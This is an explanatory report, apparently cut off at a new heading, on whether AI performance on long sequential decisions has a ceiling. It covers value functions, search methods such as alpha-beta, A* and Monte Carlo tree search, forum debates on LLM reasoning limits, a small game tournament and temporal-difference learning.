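# Is there a ceiling on how well AI can make long sequences of decisions? Search, learned value functions and the evidence

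## What a ceiling would mean, and the argument for one

A sequential decision problem is a task in which each choice changes the situation for the next one. Examples include playing chess, driving across a city, repairing a large program and running a research project. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards how to act, have studied these problems for decades. The subject drew wider attention when companies began using large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some people expect the performance of such systems to level off as tasks get longer. They argue that the possibilities multiply with every step and that something outside the system must score the outcomes.

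### A task with three choices

A game starts with a counter at 2. The player makes three moves, each of which either adds 3 to the counter or doubles it. The player's score is the counter's final value, or zero if that value is above 15.

The *state* is the situation the player faces, which here is the number on the counter and the number of moves left. The *actions* are "add" and "double". A *policy* is a rule, often a trained network, that picks an action in each state. A simple policy is "take the larger number that does not pass 15". The *reward* is the score that the task itself gives, and here it comes only at the end. The *decision horizon* is the distance between a choice and the reward it affects, which is two moves for the opening move. The *branching factor* is the average number of options at each step. Here it is 2, so the game has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences.

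The larger-number policy goes from 2 to 5 to 10, then has to add because doubling would give 20, and it earns 13 points. Doubling first looks worse, since it gives 4 where adding gives 5, but the sequence 2, 4, 7, 14 earns 14. To see this at the opening move, the player needs an estimate of the total reward still to come from each state. A *value function* supplies that estimate. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, defines the value of a state under a given policy as the expected sum of the rewards that the policy collects from there on. The opening state of the counter game is therefore worth 13 under the larger-number policy and 14 under the best one.

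The best values come from working backwards. With one move left, a counter at 7 is worth 14 (double it), a counter at 8 is worth 11 (add, since 16 is too much) and a counter at 10 is worth 13. With two moves left, 4 can become 7 or 8 and so is worth 14, while 5 can become 8 or 10 and so is worth 13. The general form of this calculation is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who popularized it in the 1950s:

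```
V(s) = max over a of E[ R(s, a) + γ · V(s′) ]
```

Here s is the current state, a is an action, R(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that follows. E is the average over chance outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. (In the counter game, γ is 1 and chance plays no part.) In other words, a state is worth what the best available action brings, counting both the immediate reward and the worth of the next state.

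A player who already has the right values doesn't need to look far ahead. At the opening, the player only has to compare 14 with 13. All the difficulty is in getting the values, which the backward calculation finds by visiting all six states in which the player has a choice. A version of the game with thirty moves has about a billion sequences, and no computer can visit every position in chess. Practical systems therefore use approximate values, which they get by search (examining possible future sequences before choosing), by learning, or by both.

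### Four limits that go by one name

In this report, a ceiling is a level of performance that a system would not exceed even with more computation, data or training of the same kind. People use the word in at least four ways.

One kind of ceiling is perfect play in a bounded task. The maximum score in the counter game is 14, so once a program earns 14 every time, its score can't improve. Every test with a maximum score has this kind of ceiling, including benchmarks that report the percentage of problems a model solves.

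Computation can also limit performance. In a very long game with irregular rules, a best sequence of moves exists and a simple procedure would find it, but not in any useful time. Faster hardware helps very little. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so a program that examined every line would need a thousand times the computation to look almost two moves further ahead. The computation needed grows steeply, but this does not set a fixed ceiling, and a better method may avoid that growth.

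The available signal can also limit what a player learns. Suppose the player learns the score only from a referee who wrongly believes that the counter may go up to 16. Practice will then lead the player to 16, which scores nothing under the real rule, and further practice will make the player repeat the mistake more reliably. Extra computation doesn't help here either, because the player needs a more accurate referee.

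The last limit is on predicting the world. Suppose a fair coin, tossed after the final move, decides whether the counter may go up to 15 or only to 12. The best policy now aims for 11, which is safe either way. A player who knew the result in advance would aim for 14 when the limit was 15 and 11 when it was 12, averaging 12.5. Training and calculation can't recover the missing 1.5 points, because that requires information about the coin.

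A ceiling in any of these senses is different from slow progress, and the speed of past improvement does not show whether one exists. A program that masters one more step every year will eventually handle a task of any length, although it may need a century to reach a hundred steps. A program can also double the length of task it handles every few months and still be close to a real limit. To identify a ceiling, one has to know whether more computation, data or training still improves performance on tasks where there is room to improve.

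### The argument in premises

In its bare form the argument for a ceiling has four premises and a conclusion. Each can fail separately.

1. *A good long-range choice requires evaluating the whole tree of possible futures.* A program that chooses well while examining a tiny share of the tree would refute this.
2. *The tree grows exponentially with the number of steps.* With b options at each of d steps there are b^d sequences, and nobody can argue with the arithmetic. It loses its force, however, where many sequences end in the same state. If the counter game offered "add 3" and "add 5", thirty moves would still make a billion sequences but only 31 different totals.
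3. *The scores must come from outside the system.* A system that learned from final results alone to judge intermediate situations accurately would refute the strong reading, on which every judgment along the way needs an outside source. A weaker reading would survive, namely that something outside must settle what counts as success.
4. *Most real tasks have no such scorer.* The evidence against this would be steady improvement on tasks that have no verifier, meaning no program or procedure that checks whether a result is correct. Skill might carry over from checkable tasks, or a trained judge might stay accurate while another system learns to please it.
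5. *Therefore capability levels off.* Performance that keeps rising on longer and longer tasks counts against the conclusion directly, though it cannot exclude a levelling-off later.

If true, the premises about the tree establish a limit on computation, and those about scoring establish a limit on learning. A chess program that plays superbly after examining a tiny fraction of the tree therefore refutes only the half of the argument about computation. It leaves open how anyone would train a system to write good laws. None of the four premises concerns unpredictability, which would cap performance even if all of them were false.

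Also, if exact evaluation is out of reach, it follows that a system will fall short of the best possible choice, but not that it will stop improving. The larger-number policy falls one point short in the counter game, and a system with approximate values could shrink that kind of shortfall for a very long time without ever closing it. To show that performance levels off, one needs a reason why the approximations should stop getting better.

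### Harth: generating thoughts and assessing them

Two writers on LessWrong, a web forum where the pace of AI has long been debated, have tried to give such a reason. Rafael Harth's *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* appeared in February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI had shown models that write out long chains of reasoning and check them before answering. Harth divides intellectual work between a thought generator, the unconscious process that produces ideas, and a thought assessor, the deliberate process of mulling an idea over and finding that it is worse than it seemed. He argues that LLMs are very strong generators with no specialized assessor, and that this lack does little harm when a question can be answered in one go but matters for sequential reasoning, in which every step depends on the one before.

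His test case is a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. The task is to find numbers such that four adjacent cards each have two neighbours that match each other, while the other three cards have neighbours that differ. Seven zeros fail because every card then has matching neighbours. But the condition on the four cards only requires every second card in that stretch to match, which suggests alternating numbers, and a small adjustment gives 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out its steps and usually made a mistake in one of them. DeepSeek's models checked their conclusions and backtracked when a check failed. DeepSeek's ordinary model found the key idea several times but still submitted a wrong answer, while R1, its reasoning model, solved the puzzle.

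Harth concluded that LLMs had only just begun to reason sequentially. He estimated that they could manage about four consecutive steps, whereas research that takes a person ten years involves an enormous number, but he admitted that he had made up the figures. He also suggested three types of step, each a subset of the one before. Type A is sequential reasoning in general. Type B is reasoning whose correctness nobody can easily verify, such as choosing a quiet defensive retreat in chess without consulting an engine. Type C is the invention of a concept that makes a problem easier to think about, such as "dietary fiber", which groups many different molecules under one name. Harth observed that people are rather bad at long chains of type A reasoning, and that they get through hundreds or thousands of implicit steps because earlier thinkers packed them into concepts. He thought models could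 do a little type A reasoning and doubted that they could do type C at all.

Harth's position differs considerably from the bare argument. His scorer is a faculty inside the mind, and LLMs lack it because of how engineers build them, which they could change. He grants that a generator can in principle do all sequential reasoning by reading its own output and continuing. His forecast is about the speed of progress. In the discussion below the post, he expected models to gain perhaps one more reliable step every so many months, with no fixed doubling time, because the difficulty seemed to him to grow exponentially with the length of an argument. His point estimate for human-level AI was over ten years, maybe fifteen. He also allowed for a "sudden jump", in which models might go from four steps to a thousand in two years if sequential reasoning is a single trick.

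The sharpest replies disputed that growth rate. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, asked for concrete tasks and proposed measuring models by how long their tasks take a person. He estimated that models could handle mathematics tasks of about half an hour and assumed that this length would double every six months, which he considered conservative. Seven doublings, or three and a half years, would then bring it to 64 hours. Harth answered that progress of one step at a time would look accelerating but not exponential on such a scale. The measurements so far support Greenblatt. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that, on software tasks from the AI evaluation group METR, the task length that models complete half the time doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. *i underestimated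 ai capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, gives a little less than two doublings a year for the whole period from 2019 through 2025. Tests can often check the results of software tasks, so these figures bear on type A more than on B or C.

Another commenter disputed the evidence for exponential difficulty. Harth had inferred it partly from DeepSeek R1's tendency to recheck answers it already had right. The commenter pointed out that nothing in R1's training rewarded short reasoning, and that a student who finishes a three-hour exam in one hour does well to spend the other two checking. This seems right, and it removes much of the support for the claim, because the length of a transcript is weak evidence of a problem's difficulty when the model isn't penalized for length.

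Several readers doubted that assessment needs its own architecture. Transformers, the network design behind LLMs, already handle vision, games and language, and these readers asked why judging a thought should be an exception. One saw no great difference between three steps and a thousand, now that developers can compare many attempts at a problem and train on the ways of dividing it up that lead to right answers. Harth replied that the brain does contain a lot of specialized architecture for assessment. He called this a crux and conceded that he had offered little evidence for it. Others asked why a known bottleneck would remain unsolved for a decade when companies have billions to spend on it. Harth replied that it depends on when you start counting. The transformer arrived 61 years after AI began in 1956, and an assessor might be as hard to develop, although he did not think 61 years was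 the right estimate either.

Some commenters thought the difficulty lay elsewhere. One suspected that models lack the ability to learn while thinking, because a deployed model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed and it can hold a new idea only in the text it is working on. Another agreed with Harth about concepts. People developed addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic over centuries, building each on earlier ones, and models were given the finished result. This commenter doubted that LLMs could have developed these concepts themselves, and no number of successes on the seven-card puzzle would answer that doubt.

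### Lunt: deep and shallow thinking

Taylor Lunt's *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking* starts with the size of the game tree. There are at least 10^120 possible games of chess, but people can play well because almost all moves are obviously bad. Lunt puts the number of games without blunders at about 10^40. Players cut the tree down using patterns and rules of thumb, which he calls critical insights. He defines deep thinking as producing new insights and shallow thinking as applying existing ones. Shallow thinking can be quick or slow, so a model that reasons step by step for an hour may still be thinking shallowly.

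Lunt's main comparison is with AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself over three days, without human examples. He estimates that training the program took 10 to 100 billion times as much computation as running the finished version for one game. The program discovered its insights during training, and the finished network only applies them. Lunt argues that an LLM in use resembles the finished network, so a system that could think deeply about any new problem would have to use computation at something like the rate of a training run each time. He guessed very roughly that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of early 2025, fell short by a factor of at least a million. At growth of 2.25 times a year, a millionfold gap would take about 17 years to close. Learning would be slower still for problems that a computer cannot simulate,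 such as those involving the human body or the economy.

The ratio is less informative than it looks. One training run gave AlphaGo Zero all the knowledge it used in every later game, so the ratio compares the computation for all of its training with the computation for a short period of play. It doesn't show how much computation a system that already knows a great deal would need to find one new idea. Lunt's use of complexity theory is also loose, as he admits in a footnote. The theory describes how the computation needed to solve a family of problems grows with their size, usually in the worst case, and "curing cancer" is not a family of that kind.

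Lunt also concedes more than his titles suggest. If a stock of insights rules out nearly all of the game tree, good play does not require evaluating all of it. AlphaGo Zero had no teacher to score its moves, only the rules of Go to determine who had won. Lunt accepts that an LLM could in theory learn chess from scratch by writing out games against itself and noting down lessons, and he credits Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, with a similar point. Commenting under the username talelore, he wrote that basically any architecture would be enough if scaled up far enough, and that ChatGPT, made enormous and given gigabytes of written memory, would eventually become superintelligent. The limit he has in mind is the resources required. In the same discussion he gave little weight to past trends, because he thinks breakthroughs come discontinuously. His position is therefore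 hard to test by plotting progress, and he looked for another kind of test.

An LLM that solves a hard problem may have remembered the key insight rather than found it. Lunt proposed testing for this with games that nobody has ever played. A program would generate a small random set of rules for a game with 2^n states and two moves available in each, and the model would have to decide whether the first player can force a win within a given number of steps. The rules would need some structure, because a wholly random game offers nothing to learn. Lunt saw no point in running the test because he thought LLMs would obviously fail. A commenter suggested an easier test, in which models and people would play a tournament of three newly invented board games, repeated every year. The commenter expected GPT-5 mostly to make legal moves and "shamble towards victory", though not as well as the average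 person, and said that a small gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be a reason to expect slower progress.

Lunt then ran a similar tournament and reported it in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*. He paired three familiar games with three he had invented: chess with Fantastical Chess, Go on a small 9×9 board with Shove, and Connect 4 with Hugs and Kisses. The players were four OpenAI models, a program that moved at random, and five people who took turns as a single player and played each game only once. Every player faced every other player once in each game, for a total of 90 games. The models received the rules, the earlier positions and a list of legal moves. A win earned one point and a draw half a point, so a player could earn at most 10 points across a familiar game and its invented counterpart.

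| Games | Random | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Fantastical Chess (most complex) | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 9×9 Go and Shove | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Connect 4 and Hugs and Kisses (simplest) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| All six | 8 | 5.5 | 12 | 14 | 27 | 23.5 |

Lunt had made three predictions. The first was that models would do worse on the invented games than on the classic ones, where they could draw on memory, but they did not. GPT-5 scored 13 points on the classic games and 14 on the new ones. The second was that models would compare worse with people as the games became more complex. The results in the table support this, but the comparison between people and GPT-5 rests on six games, one on each board, and each side won three. The third was that the gap between weak and strong models would be narrower on complex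 games, because he thought newer models had improved mainly at shallow thinking. The gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 is narrower on the chess pair (5.5 points) than on the simplest pair (7 points), as he predicted, but it is widest on the pair in between (9 points).

One commenter objected that the models were clearly improving at complex games, contrary to the hypothesis. Lunt replied that better shallow thinking helps in any game, and that he had predicted less improvement in complex games, not zero improvement. With so few games, it is hard to tell which of them is right. The tournament did answer the reader who had proposed it, since GPT-5 scored more than twice as much as GPT-4o and finished ahead of the human players.

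A first encounter with a game also probably doesn't measure deep thinking in anybody. Lunt thought the single game was unfair to his human players, who were beginners and learned as they played. He would have liked to let everyone play each game a hundred times, but was sure the models would lose because they do not keep learning between games. People also seem to search very little when they first play a board game. In experiments with more than a thousand participants and 121 games, a model that runs only a handful of shallow simulations, using simple ideas about the goal, closely matched how people judged and played the games.

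Lunt gave up on random games because a good test needs short rules and a long best strategy, and no program can measure the shortest description of the best strategy for every possible game. Such a program could also compute the shortest description of any string of text, which mathematicians have proved impossible. Researchers can still generate games and check each one by experiment. Verma, Huang and colleagues had already built such a test in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), a few months before GPT-5 appeared. They had an LLM describe new games and write them as working programs, then trained reinforcement-learning agents on each game by self-play, since an agent that gets better with practice shows that the game contains something to learn.

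## How much of the tree of possibilities has to be examined

The first premise of the argument for a ceiling is that a good long-range choice requires evaluating the whole tree of possible futures. Programmers of board games found that some branches cannot affect the decision, so a program can skip them without losing anything. Many other branches probably don't matter, and a program that skips those too has far fewer to examine but risks making a worse choice.

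### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

In a two-player game, the opponent chooses every second move. Minimax, the standard procedure for such games, starts from the final positions, where the rules fix the score, and works backwards. When it is the player's turn, a position gets the highest score among the positions that can follow it. When it is the opponent's turn, it gets the lowest, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the player. This is the same backward calculation as in the counter game, except that every second maximum is replaced by a minimum.

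Suppose the player can go left or right, and the opponent then has two replies. The replies to left give the player a score of 3 or 5, and the replies to right give 2 or 9. The opponent will choose the lower score in each case, so the player goes left and gets 3 instead of 2. The 9 doesn't affect the decision because the opponent would never allow it.

A program that has already examined left doesn't need to examine the 9. Once it finds the reply worth 2, right can be worth at most 2, which is less than the 3 available from left. Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. The program keeps track of alpha, the score the player can already secure, and beta, the score to which the opponent can already hold the player. It drops any branch whose value cannot end up between them. The move it picks is worth exactly as much as the one full minimax would pick.

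The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it had started with right, it would have needed all four scores. According to *Heuristic Search Theory* (Pearl, 1981), a survey of mathematical results on search, when there are b moves at each of d steps, alpha-beta has to examine at least b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1 final positions (for even d), and at worst all b^d. The minimum is smaller than b^d because, to prove that a position is worth at least a certain score, a program needs only one good move at each of the player's turns. It must still consider every reply, so only every second step multiplies the number of lines. Proving that the position is worth no more takes the same work from the opponent's side.

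For chess, with its 35 or so moves per position, the number of final positions to examine is:

| Method | 8 steps ahead | 16 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Every line | 2.25 trillion | 5 × 10^24 |
| Alpha-beta, best possible order | 3 million | 4.5 trillion |
| A heuristic that leaves 3 moves per step | 6,561 | 43 million |
| The same heuristic with alpha-beta, best possible order | 161 | 13,121 |

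Programs can't count on trying moves in the best possible order, since a program that always knew which move to try first would not need to search. In Pearl's model, which assigns the final scores at random, trying moves in random order only reduces the effective number of moves per step from 35 to about 13. That still leaves somewhat under a billion positions at eight steps. Real programs use a quick estimate to try promising moves first, and some have built trees only about 50% larger than the minimum.

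Alpha-beta alone refutes the premise as worded, because it can find the exact value of the tree while examining as few as one in 750,000 final positions. The number of positions examined still grows exponentially with depth, and even perfect move ordering only doubles the depth a program can reach with the same computation.

Keeping only three moves per step reduces the search far more, but the program is no longer guaranteed to find the winning move, which may be among the 32 it discards. Lunt's critical insights are heuristics of this kind.

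### Stopping before the end

Neither method can search to the end of a chess game. A typical game lasts about 57 turns, according to Parr's lecture slides *Tree Search*, and even three options at each of 57 steps make more than 10^27 sequences. Programs therefore stop at a chosen depth, estimate the value of the positions there with a fast evaluation, and run minimax as if the estimates were true scores.

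Depth and evaluation can substitute for each other. A player with perfect values needs to look only one step ahead, as in the counter game, while a player whose evaluation is worthless has to search to the end. Go was difficult for computers on both counts. Parr gives it about 200 moves per turn, against 37 for chess, and about 10^170 possible positions, against 10^47. He adds that the number of pieces on a Go board is a poor predictor of the winner, so programmers had great trouble writing an evaluation by hand. (Later programs learned one.)

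### A* and the price of an inaccurate estimate

Many tasks have no opponent, such as planning a delivery route or finding a proof. The best-known search method for them is A*, which dates from 1968. For each partial solution on its list, the program adds the length so far to an estimate of the length still to come. On a road map, the estimate might be the straight-line distance to the destination. The program takes the partial solution with the smallest total off the list and checks whether it is complete. If it isn't, the program adds all its one-step extensions to the list and repeats. As long as the estimate is never too high, the first complete solution that the program takes off the list is the shortest possible.

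Pearl describes how the effort of an A* search depends on the error in its estimate of the remaining distance. With a perfect estimate, A* reaches a goal N moves away in N search steps, and with no estimate its effort grows exponentially with N. If the error never exceeds a fixed amount, the effort grows in proportion to N. If the typical error is a fixed percentage of the remaining distance, the growth is exponential again. The effort stays within a fixed power of N only if the error grows no faster than the logarithm of the distance, which is a severe requirement.

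An exponential with a small exponent can still be cheap, though. Dinh, Dinh and colleagues (2012), in *The Time Complexity of A∗ with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces*, proved that A* expands at most

```
2 · b^(δ·d) + d · N_δ
```

partial solutions, where b is the number of options per step, d the length of the shortest solution, δ the relative error of the estimate, and N_δ the number of solutions shorter than (1 + δ)·d. Take ten options per step and a solution 20 steps away, with no other solution of similar length. Blind search may have to go through 10^20 sequences, whereas an estimate within 10% brings the number down to 220 at most. At 200 steps, the bound with the same estimate is back at about 10^20. An error of 10% thus lets the program look about ten times as far ahead for the same effort, and beyond that distance the explosion returns.

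That calculation assumed that few other solutions come close to the best one. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, studied standard planning puzzles in which this is false. In one of them, a robot with two arms has to carry balls from one room to another. The balls can go in any order, so many states lie on some shortest plan, and A* has to examine them all before it can rule out a shorter plan. Helmert and Röger assumed an estimate that is always one step too low. Even so, A* has to examine 125 states with 4 balls and 5,046,269 with 16 balls, where the best plan takes 47 steps. The larger figure is about half of all the states in the 16-ball puzzle.

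Yet the puzzle is easy to solve, because the robot can carry two balls over, come back and repeat. The exponential work came from proving that no shorter plan exists. Planning programs that only had to find a workable plan solved all 20 versions in the standard test set within a few milliseconds, while neither of two leading programs that had to find a shortest plan could solve more than 8.

### Sampling the tree

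When chance plays a part, the tree branches over outcomes as well as actions, and a single action may have millions of possible outcomes. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, described a method that examines only a sample of them. For each available action, it draws a fixed number of outcomes from a simulator, then repeats this from each resulting state down to a set depth. It then works backwards, averaging over the sampled outcomes and taking the best action at each state. Kearns and colleagues proved that this produces near-optimal choices, although the sample covers only a vanishing fraction of the tree. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states, so the method works even if there are infinitely many.

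The number of states to examine grows exponentially with the depth of the search. With 4 actions and 10 samples of each, every step multiplies the tree by 40, which makes 64,000 final states at three steps and about 4 billion at six. The required depth depends on how much later rewards count. If γ, the discount in the Bellman equation, is 0.9, rewards don't fall below 1% of their full weight until 44 steps ahead, and no computer can search 40^44 states. Estimating the value of the states where the search stops also helps here. The discount shrinks any error in that estimate on its way back to the root, so an estimate ten times as accurate saves about 22 steps of lookahead. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) includes such an estimate in the algorithm but normally sets it to zero. Researchers are still working on the exponential growth itself, and *Graph Sparse Sampling*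 (2026) tries to address it for tasks with continuous states and actions.

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on bad actions as on good ones. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which transformed computer Go from 2006 on, concentrates on what looks promising. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a loop of three steps:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree downwards, choosing a move at each level by a formula, until it reaches a position that it has not yet visited.
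2. *Evaluation.* It estimates the worth of the new position, for instance by playing random moves to the end of the game or by asking a trained network, and adds the position to the tree.
3. *Backpropagation.* It updates the average result and the visit count of every position along the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best average. The most common selection formula is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At position s, the program chooses the move whose resulting position s′ has the highest value of

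```
Q(s′) + c · √( ln n(s) / n(s′) )
```

Q(s′) is the average result of the simulations that have passed through s′, n counts visits, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 simulations one move averages 0.6 over 80 visits and another averages 0.5 over 20. With c = 1, their totals are 0.84 and 0.98, so the next simulation goes to the second move despite its lower average. With c = 0.2, it goes to the first. AlphaGo and its successors also weight each move's bonus by the probability that a trained policy assigns to the move, so most simulations go to a few plausible moves.

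UCT provably finds the best move if it runs forever. Parr points out that in practice nobody can set the exploration constant c high enough and wait long enough for that guarantee to apply, yet the method "works better than it should in many cases". It helped less in chess until programs combined it with other techniques. Parr guesses that a winning Go position has many paths to victory, so sampling will find some of them, while a chess win may depend on one exact sequence.

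### When deeper search gives worse moves

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that for an infinite class of game trees, searching deeper makes a program's decisions increasingly random. Most researchers at the time assumed that looking further ahead improved decisions. In Nau's model, every position where the choice matters has the same mix of winning and losing moves, and evaluation errors are independent from one position to the next. As the search gets deeper without reaching the end of the game, all the moves become increasingly likely to receive the same minimax value, so the program has to pick among them at random. Donald Beal reported the same effect that year.

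Pearl traced the fault to treating estimates as facts. Suppose move A leaves the opponent two replies, and the program estimates a 30% chance that the player has a forced win after one and a 40% chance after the other. Move B also leaves two replies, rated at 20% and 90%. Minimax takes the lower number for each move and picks A, at 30% against 20%. But the player has a forced win only if both replies lose for the opponent. If the chances are independent, that probability is 12% for A and 18% for B, so B is better. Pearl also defended minimax on the grounds that a real opponent who shares the program's ratings will choose the 30% reply to A and the 20% reply to B, which makes A the better move against that opponent.

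Chess and checkers programs kept improving as they searched deeper, so something in real games must counteract the harm that deeper search does in Nau's trees. In those trees, a position's neighbours reveal little about it, whereas a chess position with an extra queen mostly leads to other positions with an extra queen. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, found that the harm is counteracted if errors become less likely in deeper searches. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, still found situations in two chess endgames, in the board game kalah and in a sliding-tile puzzle where looking further ahead did harm.

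More search can also make MCTS choose worse moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated games in which they could set the "critical rate", the chance that any alternative to a correct move throws away the win. They ran UCT on 500 games per setting, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, more simulations led to worse moves under every setting they tried, but at 0.5 the effect almost vanished. They also used a strong engine to estimate critical rates for real chess positions, and 40–50% were above 0.9. These estimates don't show that chess is pathological, since the rate varies from position to position and the generated games lack much of the structure of chess. But a programmer should test whether more search helps before increasing it, as Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend.

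### Problems built to defeat search

A lock with 30 two-way switches has about a billion possible settings. If only one setting opens it and nothing else distinguishes the settings, no method can beat trying them one after another, which takes about half a billion attempts on average. If each switch clicks when it is in the right place, 30 attempts are enough. The number of possibilities is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what partial attempts reveal.

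Partial feedback can also mislead a search. In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) analysed a chain in which the player can leave or go on at every step. On a chain of 20 steps, leaving at once gives a reward of 0.95, leaving one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to zero. Only going on all 20 times gives 1. UCT tries the apparently worse option only when the exploration bonus outweighs the difference in average reward, and the bonus shrinks each time that option is tried. With AlphaGo's selection formula and no prior preference between the two actions, sending many simulations through one step of the chain takes roughly the square of that number at the step before, so the number of digits roughly doubles with each step back towards the start. The program needs more than 10^200 simulations to find the reward of 1, whereas trying every sequence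 of 20 choices would take about a million. The growth is steeper still for standard UCT.

The result holds only under narrow conditions. Orseau and Munos note that the bound does not apply to a program that never revisits an ending it has already seen. A trained policy that strongly prefers to continue would also reach the end quickly. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) compares another search method with MCTS on the same chain, but warns that such examples do not show which method is better for reward-based tasks in general.

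*Counterexamples to RL approaches blending search and learning for problem-solving* (Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers, 2024) describes a large puzzle that is hard for these approaches even though its parts are easy. It joins 30 small logic puzzles, each with 30 yes-or-no variables, and requires the program to make the first decision of every small puzzle before anything else. Each of these decisions has one right answer. If the program starts with no useful information about them and learns only that an attempt has failed, it cannot tell which of the 30 decisions were wrong. Pinon and colleagues proved that a search guided by a value function then needs at least 2^29 attempts on average, or over 500 million. Standard solvers for logic puzzles avoid this by exploiting the fact that the small puzzles are independent, so the difficulty comes from the method as much as from the problem.

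A worst-case theorem shows that some problems in a family defeat a method, but not how common those problems are. Orseau, Munos and Pinon's group all designed theirs to defeat a method. Most practical tasks give at least some accurate feedback along the way. A programmer who breaks something usually gets an error message, and a chess player who blunders usually loses a piece within a few moves. Still, a long project can resemble the chain, with every intermediate result favouring the shortcut, and faster hardware then helps very little.

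### Solving a game and winning it

Mathematicians have also proved that chess and Go are hard when generalised to boards of any size, which the theorems require because the ordinary boards are finite. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go, under Japanese rules, in 1983. No program can therefore be right about every position on every board within a time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's size. Unlike many hardness results, these do not depend on the unproved conjecture that P and NP differ.

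Playing perfectly from every position is a much higher standard than beating people. IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, when nobody knew whether perfect play from the opening position wins for White or draws. Deep Blue only had to choose better moves than Kasparov, which it could do while misjudging many positions.

Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, took the world checkers title from its human rivals in 1994. Its developers, led by Jonathan Schaeffer, solved the game 13 years later, in 2007, proving that it ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The proof took on the order of 10^14 calculations, while the game has about 5 × 10^20 positions.

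## How a program learns to score positions for itself

A search that stops before the end of a game needs a score that estimates how good each position is. The third premise of the argument for a ceiling is that these scores must come from outside the system. For decades they did, because programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand. Later programs learned to score positions from the results of their own games.

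### Reward and value

The reward is separate from the scores a program learns to give positions. It defines the task. A Go player gets a point for winning, and nothing the player learns about Go can change that. Researchers treat the reward calculation as part of the environment, even when it runs on the same computer as the player, because the player cannot change it at will.

The value of a position is a prediction of later reward, so a player can test it against what happens. If a player keeps losing from a position it rated as winning, the rating is too high, and the player can lower it without anyone grading the position.

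### Learning from the end of the game or from the next step

The simplest way to learn values is Monte Carlo estimation. The program plays to the end, notes the total reward that followed each state, and averages over many games. If it has won 12 of the 20 games that passed through a position, and a win counts as 1, the position is worth 0.6. Instead of storing every result, the program can move its estimate part of the way towards each new one:

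```
V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]
```

G is the total reward that followed state s, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the end. After every step, it corrects the estimate using the estimate for the next state:

```
V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]
```

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. V(s′) is the program's estimate one step later, so it reflects what happened during that step. Updating one estimate from a later one is called bootstrapping.

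In a simple example, state A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to the end. The only reward is 1 point for the last step. All values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. On the first run, the values of A and B don't change, because the next state's value is still 0. At C the program receives the reward, and C's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. On the second run, B leads to a state worth 0.5, so B's value rises to 0.25, while A's value stays at 0 until the third run.

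| After run | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

The value spreads backwards from the reward, one step per run, until all three states approach their true value of 1, so the program learns that A is a good state without being given that information.

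Monte Carlo estimation is faster on this chain, since it would raise all three values to 0.5 after a single run. TD learning does better when different paths lead to the same position. Suppose a player has reached position B in 100 games and won 75 of them. In the next game, the player reaches B through a new position, A, and loses. The Monte Carlo average for A is now 0, based on one game. TD learning moves A's estimate towards B's value of roughly 0.75, which draws on all the earlier games. The TD estimate is better as long as the chance of winning from B doesn't depend on how the player got there.

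Both methods need the reward. If the last step of the chain gave no reward, all three values would stay at 0 no matter how many times the program went through the chain.

### Positions that the program has never seen

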